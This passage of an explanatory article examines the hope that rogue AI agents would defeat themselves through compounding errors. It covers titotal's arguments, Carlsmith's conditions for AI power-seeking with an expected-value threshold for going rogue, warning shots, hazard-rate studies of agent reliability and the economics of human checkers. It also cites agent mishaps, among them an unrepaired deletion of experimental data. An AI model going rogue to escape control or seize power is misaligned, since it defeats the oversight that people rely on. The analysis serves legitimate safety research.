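# Commercial gains in AI agent reliability and the hope that a rogue agent would defeat itself

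## What is the hope that a rogue AI agent would defeat itself?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent repairing a program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours, with nobody watching each step. Developers sell agents for programming, research and office work, and agents that can finish longer jobs alone save more human labour.

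Agents also fail most on long jobs. Suppose a family asks an agent to arrange a trip to a wedding abroad. The invitation gives the date as 5/6, meaning 5 June, but the agent reads it as 6 May. It then books flights, a hotel, a hire car and a dog-sitter, all for matching dates in May. The agent made only one mistake in perhaps forty steps, but it came at the start, so the whole job is useless. This is an example of error compounding, in which the chance of finishing a task falls as the number of steps that can go wrong grows, even when per-step reliability (the chance of getting a single step right) is high.

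A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend ("aim" here means only what the agent's behaviour works towards). A rogue agent is a misaligned agent that acts outside its authority, for instance to escape its developer's control or to gain power. People who study AI risk worry about rogue agents because money, computers and influence are useful for almost any aim, so an agent with an odd aim may have reason to seek them. Some people hope that a rogue agent would fail because escape and takeover are long tasks, and errors compound over long tasks.

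### The argument and the challenge to it

Set out step by step, the self-defeat argument runs like this:

1. A plan to escape a developer's control, or to gain power on a large scale, is long. It has many steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones.
2. Agents fail at long tasks, because small errors add up.
3. A failure in such a plan either ends it or exposes it to people who can shut the agent down.
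4. So a rogue agent no more able than today's would fail, and people would catch it before it did harm on a large scale.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. When the travel agent gets the date wrong, a parent who reads the confirmation email can correct it, and the family loses an hour. A similar mistake does more damage to a rogue agent's plan than to a paid job if somebody is watching, because anyone who notices it has a reason to stop the agent rather than help it.

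The conclusion concerns ability alone. It grants the worst about the agent's aims and denies that the agent could act on them, which makes it an inability argument: a case for a model's safety which says that it could not cause the harm even if it tried. The words "no more able than today's" also put an expiry date on it, and the challenge starts from there:

1. The weakness in the second premise is the same one that makes agents poor workers, and customers pay developers to remove it.
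2. The improvement is general. An agent that has become better at planning, checking its work and recovering from slips in paid jobs is better at these things in any long task, a rogue plan included.
3. So the protection goes as the product improves.

A developer that sets out to sell a better AI bookkeeper, with no thought of rogue agents, would produce this outcome as a side effect.

### Who has held the hope

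One of the plainest statements of this hope comes from titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk post. One scenario in the discussion under titotal's post *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* is an AI that builds up wealth and power through a company or small country whose leaders think they control the AI. titotal expects this plan to fail for early AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) because it is "multistep, highly complicated, and requires interactions with a lot of humans". Nobody has training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so the AI would have to guess at some steps and would get some wrong. titotal writes, "If we discover it before it's ready to defeat us, it loses." An early version of the post called the bugginess of AI "a very good thing for AI safety",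 but titotal reworded the passage after a reader objected that AI safety exists as a field precisely because AIs will have bugs.

The hope is only that early rogue AIs will fail, leaving "enough breathing room" to get alignment good enough to avert extinction, even if some later AI could be a real threat. An AI needs a certain level of intelligence and freedom from bugs to escape and attempt an attack on humanity. It needs another level, which titotal puts much higher, for the attack to succeed. If the gap between the two levels is wide, many versions will try and fail before any version can win.

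In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), named after a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready, titotal builds on that gap, starting with the faults of existing systems. ChatGPT 3.5 contradicted itself on a simple physics question about a falling elephant, and in one study of medical references, hallucination rates averaged 31% for version 3.5 and 29% for version 4. Those models are old now, and titotal expected such rates to fall. The argument depends only on some AIs remaining foolish in some respects, much as Richard Smalley won a Nobel prize in chemistry and became a creationist late in life.

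A toy model shows how a few overconfident AIs could undermine the rest. A thousand rogue AIs each estimate how many years they must prepare before an attack is likely to succeed. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of two years. Each AI attacks once it has prepared for as long as it thinks necessary, so the most overconfident one moves first. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years, or at 7.5 years with only ten AIs. Each AI has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none attacks too early is 1 in 8 with three AIs and 1 in 1,024 with ten. A premature attack of this kind is a "warning shot", a failure that alerts people to the danger without destroying them.

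How reassuring this is depends on how independent the guesses are. Copies of a single model would probably make the same misjudgement, so a thousand of them would amount to a single attacker. In titotal's scenario, there are many AIs with very different training. In the post, titotal presents the simulations as illustrations and concedes that the reasoning fails if an AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to unstoppable in almost no time.

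A related but separate hope is that even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would not be powerful enough to endanger humanity. *What if superintelligence is just weak* attributes this view to Dean W. Ball, a former AI policy adviser at the Trump White House, and replies that an AI need not be all-powerful to wipe people out; being better than they are is enough. This hope rests on how hard the world is to control, an obstacle that even an agent that never made mistakes would face. The posts by titotal combine the two hopes, treating the subjugation of humanity as both close to impossibly hard and error-prone. Only the part about errors is directly open to challenge from commercial demand for reliability.

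### Which precondition unreliability removes

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith lists three groups of conditions that must hold before an AI seeks power in the way loss-of-control scenarios describe.

- Agency: the AI can search over plans, choose one and execute it; such planning really does drive its behaviour in the case at hand; its later behaviour is coherent enough to carry the chosen plan through; and its search takes in at least one plan that involves going rogue.
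- Motivation: some part of what moves the AI concerns outcomes in the world, and reaches far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it.
- Incentive: given all its options and motivations, going rogue comes out ahead of the best alternative.

(Carlsmith's name for the second motivation condition is "adequate time horizon". The time horizon that researchers measure in agents is something else: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.)

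Unreliability bears most directly on the third agency condition, which he calls "adequate execution coherence". An AI lacks this if it abandons or undermines its plan by pursuing other priorities, which he compares to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. An agent that sticks to its plan but fails because it mistypes a crucial command still has execution coherence.

The mistyped command enters Carlsmith's framework through the incentives, because it lowers the odds of success. A little algebra makes the effect visible. Let *S* be the value of a successful rogue attempt by the agent's own standards, counting both the power gained and anything the agent is averse to doing on the way. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt, *N* the value of the best option that is not rogue, and *p* the agent's estimate of its chance of success. An agent that weighs outcomes by their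 probability goes rogue when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or, if *S* is greater than *F*, when *p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

Carlsmith does not assume that AIs calculate this strictly, but a numerical example illustrates the reasoning. If *S* is 100, *F* is −20 and *N* is 40, the agent goes rogue only if it rates its chances of success above one half. An unreliable agent that rates them at 10% keeps working. If its developer then makes it reliable enough to rate them at 60%, it goes rogue, even though its motives have not changed.

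So unreliability can protect people in two ways. An agent that accurately judges its own weakness may never attack, and an agent that overrates itself attacks and fails. Only the failed attack gives people a warning. But a low chance of success does not deter every agent. titotal imagines one that values success so highly that it would attack at odds of a million to one. In the formula, *S* is then very large and the threshold is close to zero.

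Carlsmith's essay already contains the challenge to the self-defeat argument. He writes that AI designers are aiming for execution coherence, planning ability and a concern with real-world results anyway, because they want agents that can complete a week-long coding project or run a company. In his view, existing agents already have these properties, at least in weak forms. He is more doubtful about the rest of the list. He sees no strong argument that AIs with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, and he finds it much less clear that the incentive conditions will hold by default. On this account, commercial development produces much of the competence that a rogue agent needs, but the motive has to come from somewhere else.

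### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides can accept that agents err and that developers are working to make them err less. They disagree about whether reliability gained on paid work carries over to plans that nobody trained the agent for or paid for. In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, one reader argued that "some lab will realize that non-stupid AI could be more useful". Another added that the first version able to do anything much will have had enough debugging to be a threat. titotal replied that debugging happens within particular domains. Nobody fixes the geopolitical skills of an AI built to make paperclips, and nobody was asking for an image generator that understood quantum mechanics. Developers might even keep an AI deliberately ignorant in a few dangerous areas, such as biochemistry, without hurting its performance. Readers answered that a generally capable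 AI would learn new fields from books, as educated people do, with no special training. titotal did concede that an AI trained across a huge number of domains is far more likely to succeed at takeover than one trained to solve maths problems. That concession matters more now that developers sell the same model for many kinds of work.

Some readers also disagreed with titotal about how long a rogue plan has to be and how many mistakes it can survive. One pointed to Go, where programs went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. In reply, titotal said that a program can practise Go against itself at machine speed, whereas self-driving cars took far longer than people expected because unusual events keep happening on the road, and that most of the work of a takeover would resemble driving. Another reader thought that an AI aware of its own shortcomings would avoid any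 plan that required a skill it lacked, or wait until it had learned the skill. In titotal's view, some untried steps are unavoidable, and waiting is also risky because people may discover the AI or a rival may overtake it.

How many mistakes a rogue AI's plan can survive also depends on how people respond to them. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI able to win would not make clumsy mistakes, and that people will shrug off the failures of weaker ones: "When the AIs try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news." If that is right, exposing a plan only delays the next attempt, which may come from a more capable AI. The essay dates from August 2025, before the incidents of 2026 tested its prediction. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective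 Altruism Forum, is somewhat more hopeful. Early safety arguments often assumed that no meaningful warning would come before catastrophe, and the post argues that this assumption is weaker now that AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

A takeover plan needs an agent that keeps the same aim throughout, and it remains unclear whether agents will. Customers pay for something similar, an agent that stays on its assigned job, but such an agent may or may not also have a steady aim of its own. Much depends on what kind of errors capable agents make. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. If incoherence dominates, a misaligned agent's failures will resemble industrial accidents, with no consistent direction. If bias dominates, the agent's errors will push toward the same outcome each time, and it will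 get further toward that outcome as it gets better at carrying out tasks.

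## Why do small error rates ruin long tasks?

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will complete the wedding trip, which has about forty steps, without a mistake only about two times in three. On a job of 500 steps, it will succeed less than once in a hundred attempts. Both the self-defeat argument and the challenge to it start from this arithmetic, which explains why agents fail at long jobs and why a modest improvement in accuracy can stop them failing. Real agents follow it only loosely, and some of the departures support the self-defeat argument while others weaken it.

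### The simple model

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of finishing all *n* is *p*ⁿ. To find the longest task that the agent finishes with probability *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

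*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent with a 99% success rate per step can finish tasks of up to about 69 steps (0.693/0.01005) at least half the time. At 99.9%, the limit is about 693 steps. The table gives approximate horizons, in steps, for other success rates.

| Per-step reliability | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
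| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is almost exactly −(1 − *p*). The 50% horizon is therefore roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Raising per-step success from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.9%, also a gain of about one percentage point, adds more than 600 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to explain why progress in AI can look slower than it is. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on a test of single questions seems to have nearly stopped improving, but its 50% horizon has doubled from 34 steps to 69. The next doubling takes another half a percentage point, and the one after that a quarter. Horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while the gains in per-step accuracy shrink towards zero.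 A developer could weaken the protection that the self-defeat argument relies on through improvements too small to show up on most tests.

### Following a plan without making one

Sinha and colleagues suspected that many failures on long tasks happen while a model carries out a plan, even when the plan is sound. To test this, they gave models the whole plan and all the knowledge it required. Each model received a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

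All but the two smallest models nearly always got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so its per-step accuracy must have dropped during the task.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The growing length of the conversation might have been confusing the model, or its earlier mistakes might have been leading it to make new ones. The researchers separated the two by rewriting the record of the model's previous answers to include a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) lost almost nothing. With errors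 in the record, accuracy dropped further, and making the model larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors "self-conditioning". It may happen because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning first also let models complete much longer tasks. The researchers measured the longest list of words a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly managed no more than six words. Among models that reasoned first, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result implies about one error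 in ten thousand steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in two thousand.

The models tested were from 2025, and adding up numbers is very different from real work. The task contained no surprises and allowed only one correct path, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Still, the experiment found a cause of compounding errors that a general change in training fixed and larger model size did not.

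### Half-lives

Real jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted time instead. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests agents on the same tasks. His model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if an agent has not yet failed, its chance of fatal failure in the next minute of the task is always the same. These minutes measure the time a human would need, however long the agent takes.

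The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is ½ raised to the power *t*/*T*. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord thought the most likely explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering once one has failed.

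The model fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about 1/69 of it. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time METR had then measured, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, so a customer who needs near-certainty would have to wait that much longer. Faster doubling shortens the wait in proportion.

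For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the constant-hazard prediction given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The constant-hazard model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. This estimate is also noisy (METR attributed the upper end of its 50% estimate, over 20 hours, to limited data), but both models failed more often on shorter tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

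### A falling hazard

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is exp[−(*t*/*c*)ᵏ]. The constant *c* sets the general level of risk. As the task goes on, the hazard stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1.

Ord accepted Hamilton's result and gave up his own hypothesis in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton had found that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but *k* had barely changed. If the curve describes what happens inside a task, people become much less likely to fail once they have got through the first part of a job, and so do agents, but to a smaller degree.

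The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart if the hazard falls during a task. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that gives 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than Ord's original 93. The two measured horizons alone imply a *k* of about 0.48, between the usual values for agents and for humans. Ord had expected a more humanlike *k* for this model because its measured horizons were so far apart, and he was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was about the same as for other agents.

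The lower value of *k* gives an agent a better chance on very long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With *k* at 0.6 it succeeds about once in sixteen, which weakens the argument that a rogue agent would defeat itself.

Nobody knows how short a task has to be before an agent is almost certain to finish it. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives about fifteen seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. The curves agree in the middle, where there is plenty of data, but diverge where failures are so rare that it would take a very large number of runs to observe them. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain",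 and much commercial work needs at least that level of reliability.

### How errors cluster

Researchers who follow agents step by step have found what looks like a rising hazard rather than a falling one. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine AI models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Of the three curves compared, the simple model's fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. But in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

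In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links and did so 87% of the time with eight. If the second eight links were as reliable as the first, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen (0.87 squared), but it managed only 13%. Mittal also found that accuracy fell faster when models were given a shortened record of their work, so the length of the text was probably not the main cause. Her study has a single author, and many of its models are small or old, so its percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. Accuracy may also have fallen within runs because agents left single errors unrepaired, which made the following steps wrong as well.

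Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also argue in *Beyond pass@1* that success decays faster than the simple model predicts. They tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 attempts. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, the model would have solved 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the long tasks, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 53.5% of the short tasks, which predicts 28.6% for tasks twice as long, but it solved only 12.1% of those.

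The comparison depends on how one measures length. The long tasks take a person between 30 minutes and two hours, at least six times as long as the short ones, which take up to five minutes. Raising 0.758 to the sixth power gives 19%, slightly less than Qwen3 30B achieved. Counting steps is no simpler, because some document-processing jobs that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, while programming jobs of the same length need 15 to 25. The three strongest models still solved about 80% of the tasks that take a person two hours or more.

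Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In programming, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If errors were independent, the two figures in each pair would be the same.

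After its first mistake, an agent went on to fail the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a person who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong. The pattern held across four harnesses (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and retries). But in about 43% of failed runs, the researchers found no single turning point, and the trouble built up gradually.

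When errors cluster, an agent is more likely to finish a long task without one than its average error rate suggests. The programming figures imply that about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over a long run. If those errors were independent, an agent would complete 28 steps, the average length of a programming run in the study, without an error about 25% of the time. Because the errors cluster, the chance of a first error is only 3% per step, and the agent completes all 28 without an error about 43% of the time. Anyone who judged a rogue agent's prospects from its average error rate would therefore underestimate them.

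*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that nobody caught, made by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. With a constant error rate of 5% per step, half of all 100-step runs would contain their first mistake by step 14, so an early first mistake doesn't mean that agents are most at risk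 at the start.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and concludes that the idea that errors compound independently from step to step is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly wrong in some runs and rarely recovered, so few runs had a result close to the average.

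### Why the hazard can seem to fall

An agent that has just made a mistake is more likely to make another, yet in Hamilton's curves the hazard falls as a task goes on. Both can be true because METR's curve does not follow an agent through a single task. Each point on it comes from different tasks, and longer tasks can differ from shorter ones in ways other than length.

When a test mixes easy and hard tasks, the overall hazard (the chance that an agent that has succeeded so far fails in the next minute) can fall as tasks get longer, even if no task becomes safer as it goes along. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length, and an agent has a constant chance of fatal error in each minute of human work, 1% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. Increasing the task length from zero to one minute lowers the overall success rate by 5.5%. Increasing it from 60 to 61 minutes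 lowers the success rate by only about 1% of its value, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at that length and its successes come from the easy ones. The overall hazard has therefore fallen about fivefold. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks produces a stronger version of the same effect.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it is a general problem. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the same curve could come from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks with rising ones. Opus 4.5's ratio is about 0.09, well below that threshold. Hamilton's result therefore describes the curve correctly, but it doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

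Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs. For five leading models in the original suite, the estimates suggested that the hazard rises during a task. In METR's updated suite, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also allows that the apparent rise could arise because human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

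A constant hazard per minute assumes that each extra minute of human work exposes an agent to the same risk, which seems to be wrong for some task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take thirty. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

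All this affects how to interpret the one-in-sixteen chance of success on a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon. The agent might have a small chance on any such task, or it might complete one in sixteen of these tasks nearly every time and never complete the rest. In the second case, the average doesn't show whether an escape plan is among the tasks it can complete.

### What recovery is worth

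The simple model assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent, or its harness, catches and repairs a share *r* of errors before they do lasting damage. A step then ruins the task only if the agent makes an error and nothing repairs it, so the effective error rate is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and its horizon rises to 693 steps. The agent still makes mistakes just as often, but recovery lengthens its horizon as much as a tenfold cut in errors would. The two improvements multiply, so if the agent also made a tenth as many errors, its horizon would be about 6,900 steps.

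The study by Rahman and colleagues gives some idea of how much *r* varies. In programming, agents usually overlooked their own mistakes, but they still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, because a failing test or an error message revealed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had much less feedback. With these figures, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 82 steps for programming and 16 for computer use. Without any recovery, the horizons would be 23 and 13. The calculation is rough, because the researchers counted runs that ended in success rather than individual repairs, but it suggests that recovery accounts for more of the gap than the original error rates do.

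An agent cannot recover from some errors. One agent in the study ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The self-defeat argument relies on such errors, because a rogue agent that has exposed itself cannot make people forget what they saw. An agent's *r* may therefore be much lower when it goes rogue than when it fixes a program, even if it is equally skilled at both.

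### When trying again helps

Retrying is the simplest form of recovery, but it only fixes failures that happen by chance. If an agent has probability *q* of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With *q* at 50%, five attempts raise the chance of success to 97%. But if the agent succeeds 50% of the time because it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, five attempts leave its success rate at 50%, because it can't do the remaining tasks.

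Testing an AI repeatedly on each task can distinguish the two cases, which a single success rate cannot do. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% of them on all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and much weaker on others. Zhao reports a similar pattern in METR's data, where all of an AI's runs at a given task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

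Much of what looks like unreliability is probably inability to do particular tasks. More attempts will not fix that, although a model that has learned the missing skill might succeed. Even when failures are due to chance, retrying helps only if something can tell a good attempt from a bad one and the effects of a failed attempt can be undone. A programming agent with tests and a fresh copy of the files meets both conditions. An agent that has emailed the wrong person can send a correction, but it cannot take back the first message.

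## What do customers pay for when they pay for reliability?

A company whose agent emails the wrong person might lose nothing, or it might lose a client. The cost of such mistakes determines how reliable an agent has to be before a customer will let it work alone, and so how much a developer can earn by improving it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct result is worth *V* to a customer and a wrong one costs the customer *L*, with the cost of running the agent already counted in both. If the agent is right with probability *p* and nobody checks its work, the customer gains *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* per job on average. That is more than zero only when

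*p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*)

When a mistake costs as much as a success earns (*L* = *V*), as it might for a shop that uses an agent to draft product descriptions, the agent has to be right more than half the time to be worth using. A mistake might cost nine times as much (*L* = 9*V*) if the agent pays the shop's suppliers, and the agent would then have to be right more than 90% of the time.

A higher threshold limits an agent to shorter jobs. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 90% horizon is about 15% of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could then work alone on jobs of up to ten hours when *L* = *V*, but only up to about an hour and a half when *L* = 9*V*.

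The customer can also pay someone to check the work. If a check costs *c* and catches every mistake before it does damage, the average gain is *pV* − *c*. The table compares the two arrangements for a job with *V* = 100, *L* = 900 and *c* = 20.

| Success rate | Average gain without checking | Average gain with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −400 | 30 |
| 80% | −100 | 60 |
| 90% | 0 | 70 |
| 95% | 50 | 75 |
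| 99% | 90 | 79 |

With a checker, even an agent that is wrong half the time is worth having, which helps explain why unreliable agents found buyers. The customer does better without the checker once *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*, or 97.8% in this example. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, the threshold falls to 95.6%.

Each extra percentage point of success is worth 1 while the customer checks everything, and 10 once the checking stops, because it then also avoids a share of the 900 loss. Gains in reliability are therefore worth the most near the top of the scale, where small improvements in per-step accuracy also add the most to the length of the tasks an agent can complete. A customer who buys enough reliability to do without a checker also loses an observer who might have caught a rogue agent, which matters to the argument that such an agent would defeat itself.

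On long jobs, reliability can be worth more than a lower price. Suppose a customer can test each result and reruns the agent until one passes. With a constant hazard, a job four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon takes sixteen attempts on average. Halving the price of an attempt halves the bill, but doubling the horizon reduces the average to four attempts, which cuts the bill to a quarter.

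### What firms report

Firms that already use agents mostly buy supervised ones. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Asked to rank their priorities in developing agents, 38% put "core technical performance" first, a category that covers reliability, robustness and scalability. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%.

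In the same survey, 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 laid out the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. One team let its agent write bug reports for engineers but did not let it change the live system. Teams also said that running costs were negligible compared with the salaries of the experts whose work the agents did, which suggests that reliability limited them more than price did.

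Pan and colleagues recruited people through conferences and their own contacts and studied systems that had reached real users, so their sample mostly leaves out firms that gave up on agents because of errors. The data end in November 2025, and agents have improved since. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers may deliberately keep humans regularly involved even after agents improve. If so, customers will keep paying for observers longer than the break-even rule implies.

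Demand for agents has grown, at least among large firms. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before, and one in five said operating costs had limited their use of AI. The survey figures given here do not separate unreliability from other reasons for holding back.

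In an earlier survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey asked about 500 organisations more directly what stood in the way of scaling up agents. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds named security and risk as the top barrier, well ahead of technical limitations, and 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk. The respondents worked in AI governance, risk management or investment, so they may worry about risk more than their colleagues do. "Security and risk" is also broad, and could include agents that make mistakes, exceed their instructions or are hijacked by an attacker.

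The surveys make it likely that unreliability holds back sales, but they don't measure how much more customers would pay for an agent that failed half as often. Developers' advertising gives a further clue. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 at a high price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge). Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, answering that customers should look at "the price per task". Failed attempts also use tokens, so the price of a finished task falls as reliability rises. OpenAI also advertised that the model could handle jobs with many steps without drifting from its instructions.

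OpenAI made a similar pitch for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. It also promotes the model's results on legal assignments that call for an accurate document meeting every requirement of a detailed brief. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but they show what the company thinks customers want.

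### Reliability is several things

The break-even rule measures reliability by the success rate alone. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power divide reliability into parts, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) does the same for agents, with twelve measures in four groups.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where an agent might issue a refund or change a booking. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model tried every task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail at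 random 20% of the time.

| Dimension | What a customer would ask | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Would the agent get the same result if it did the job again? | Low for all models; smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
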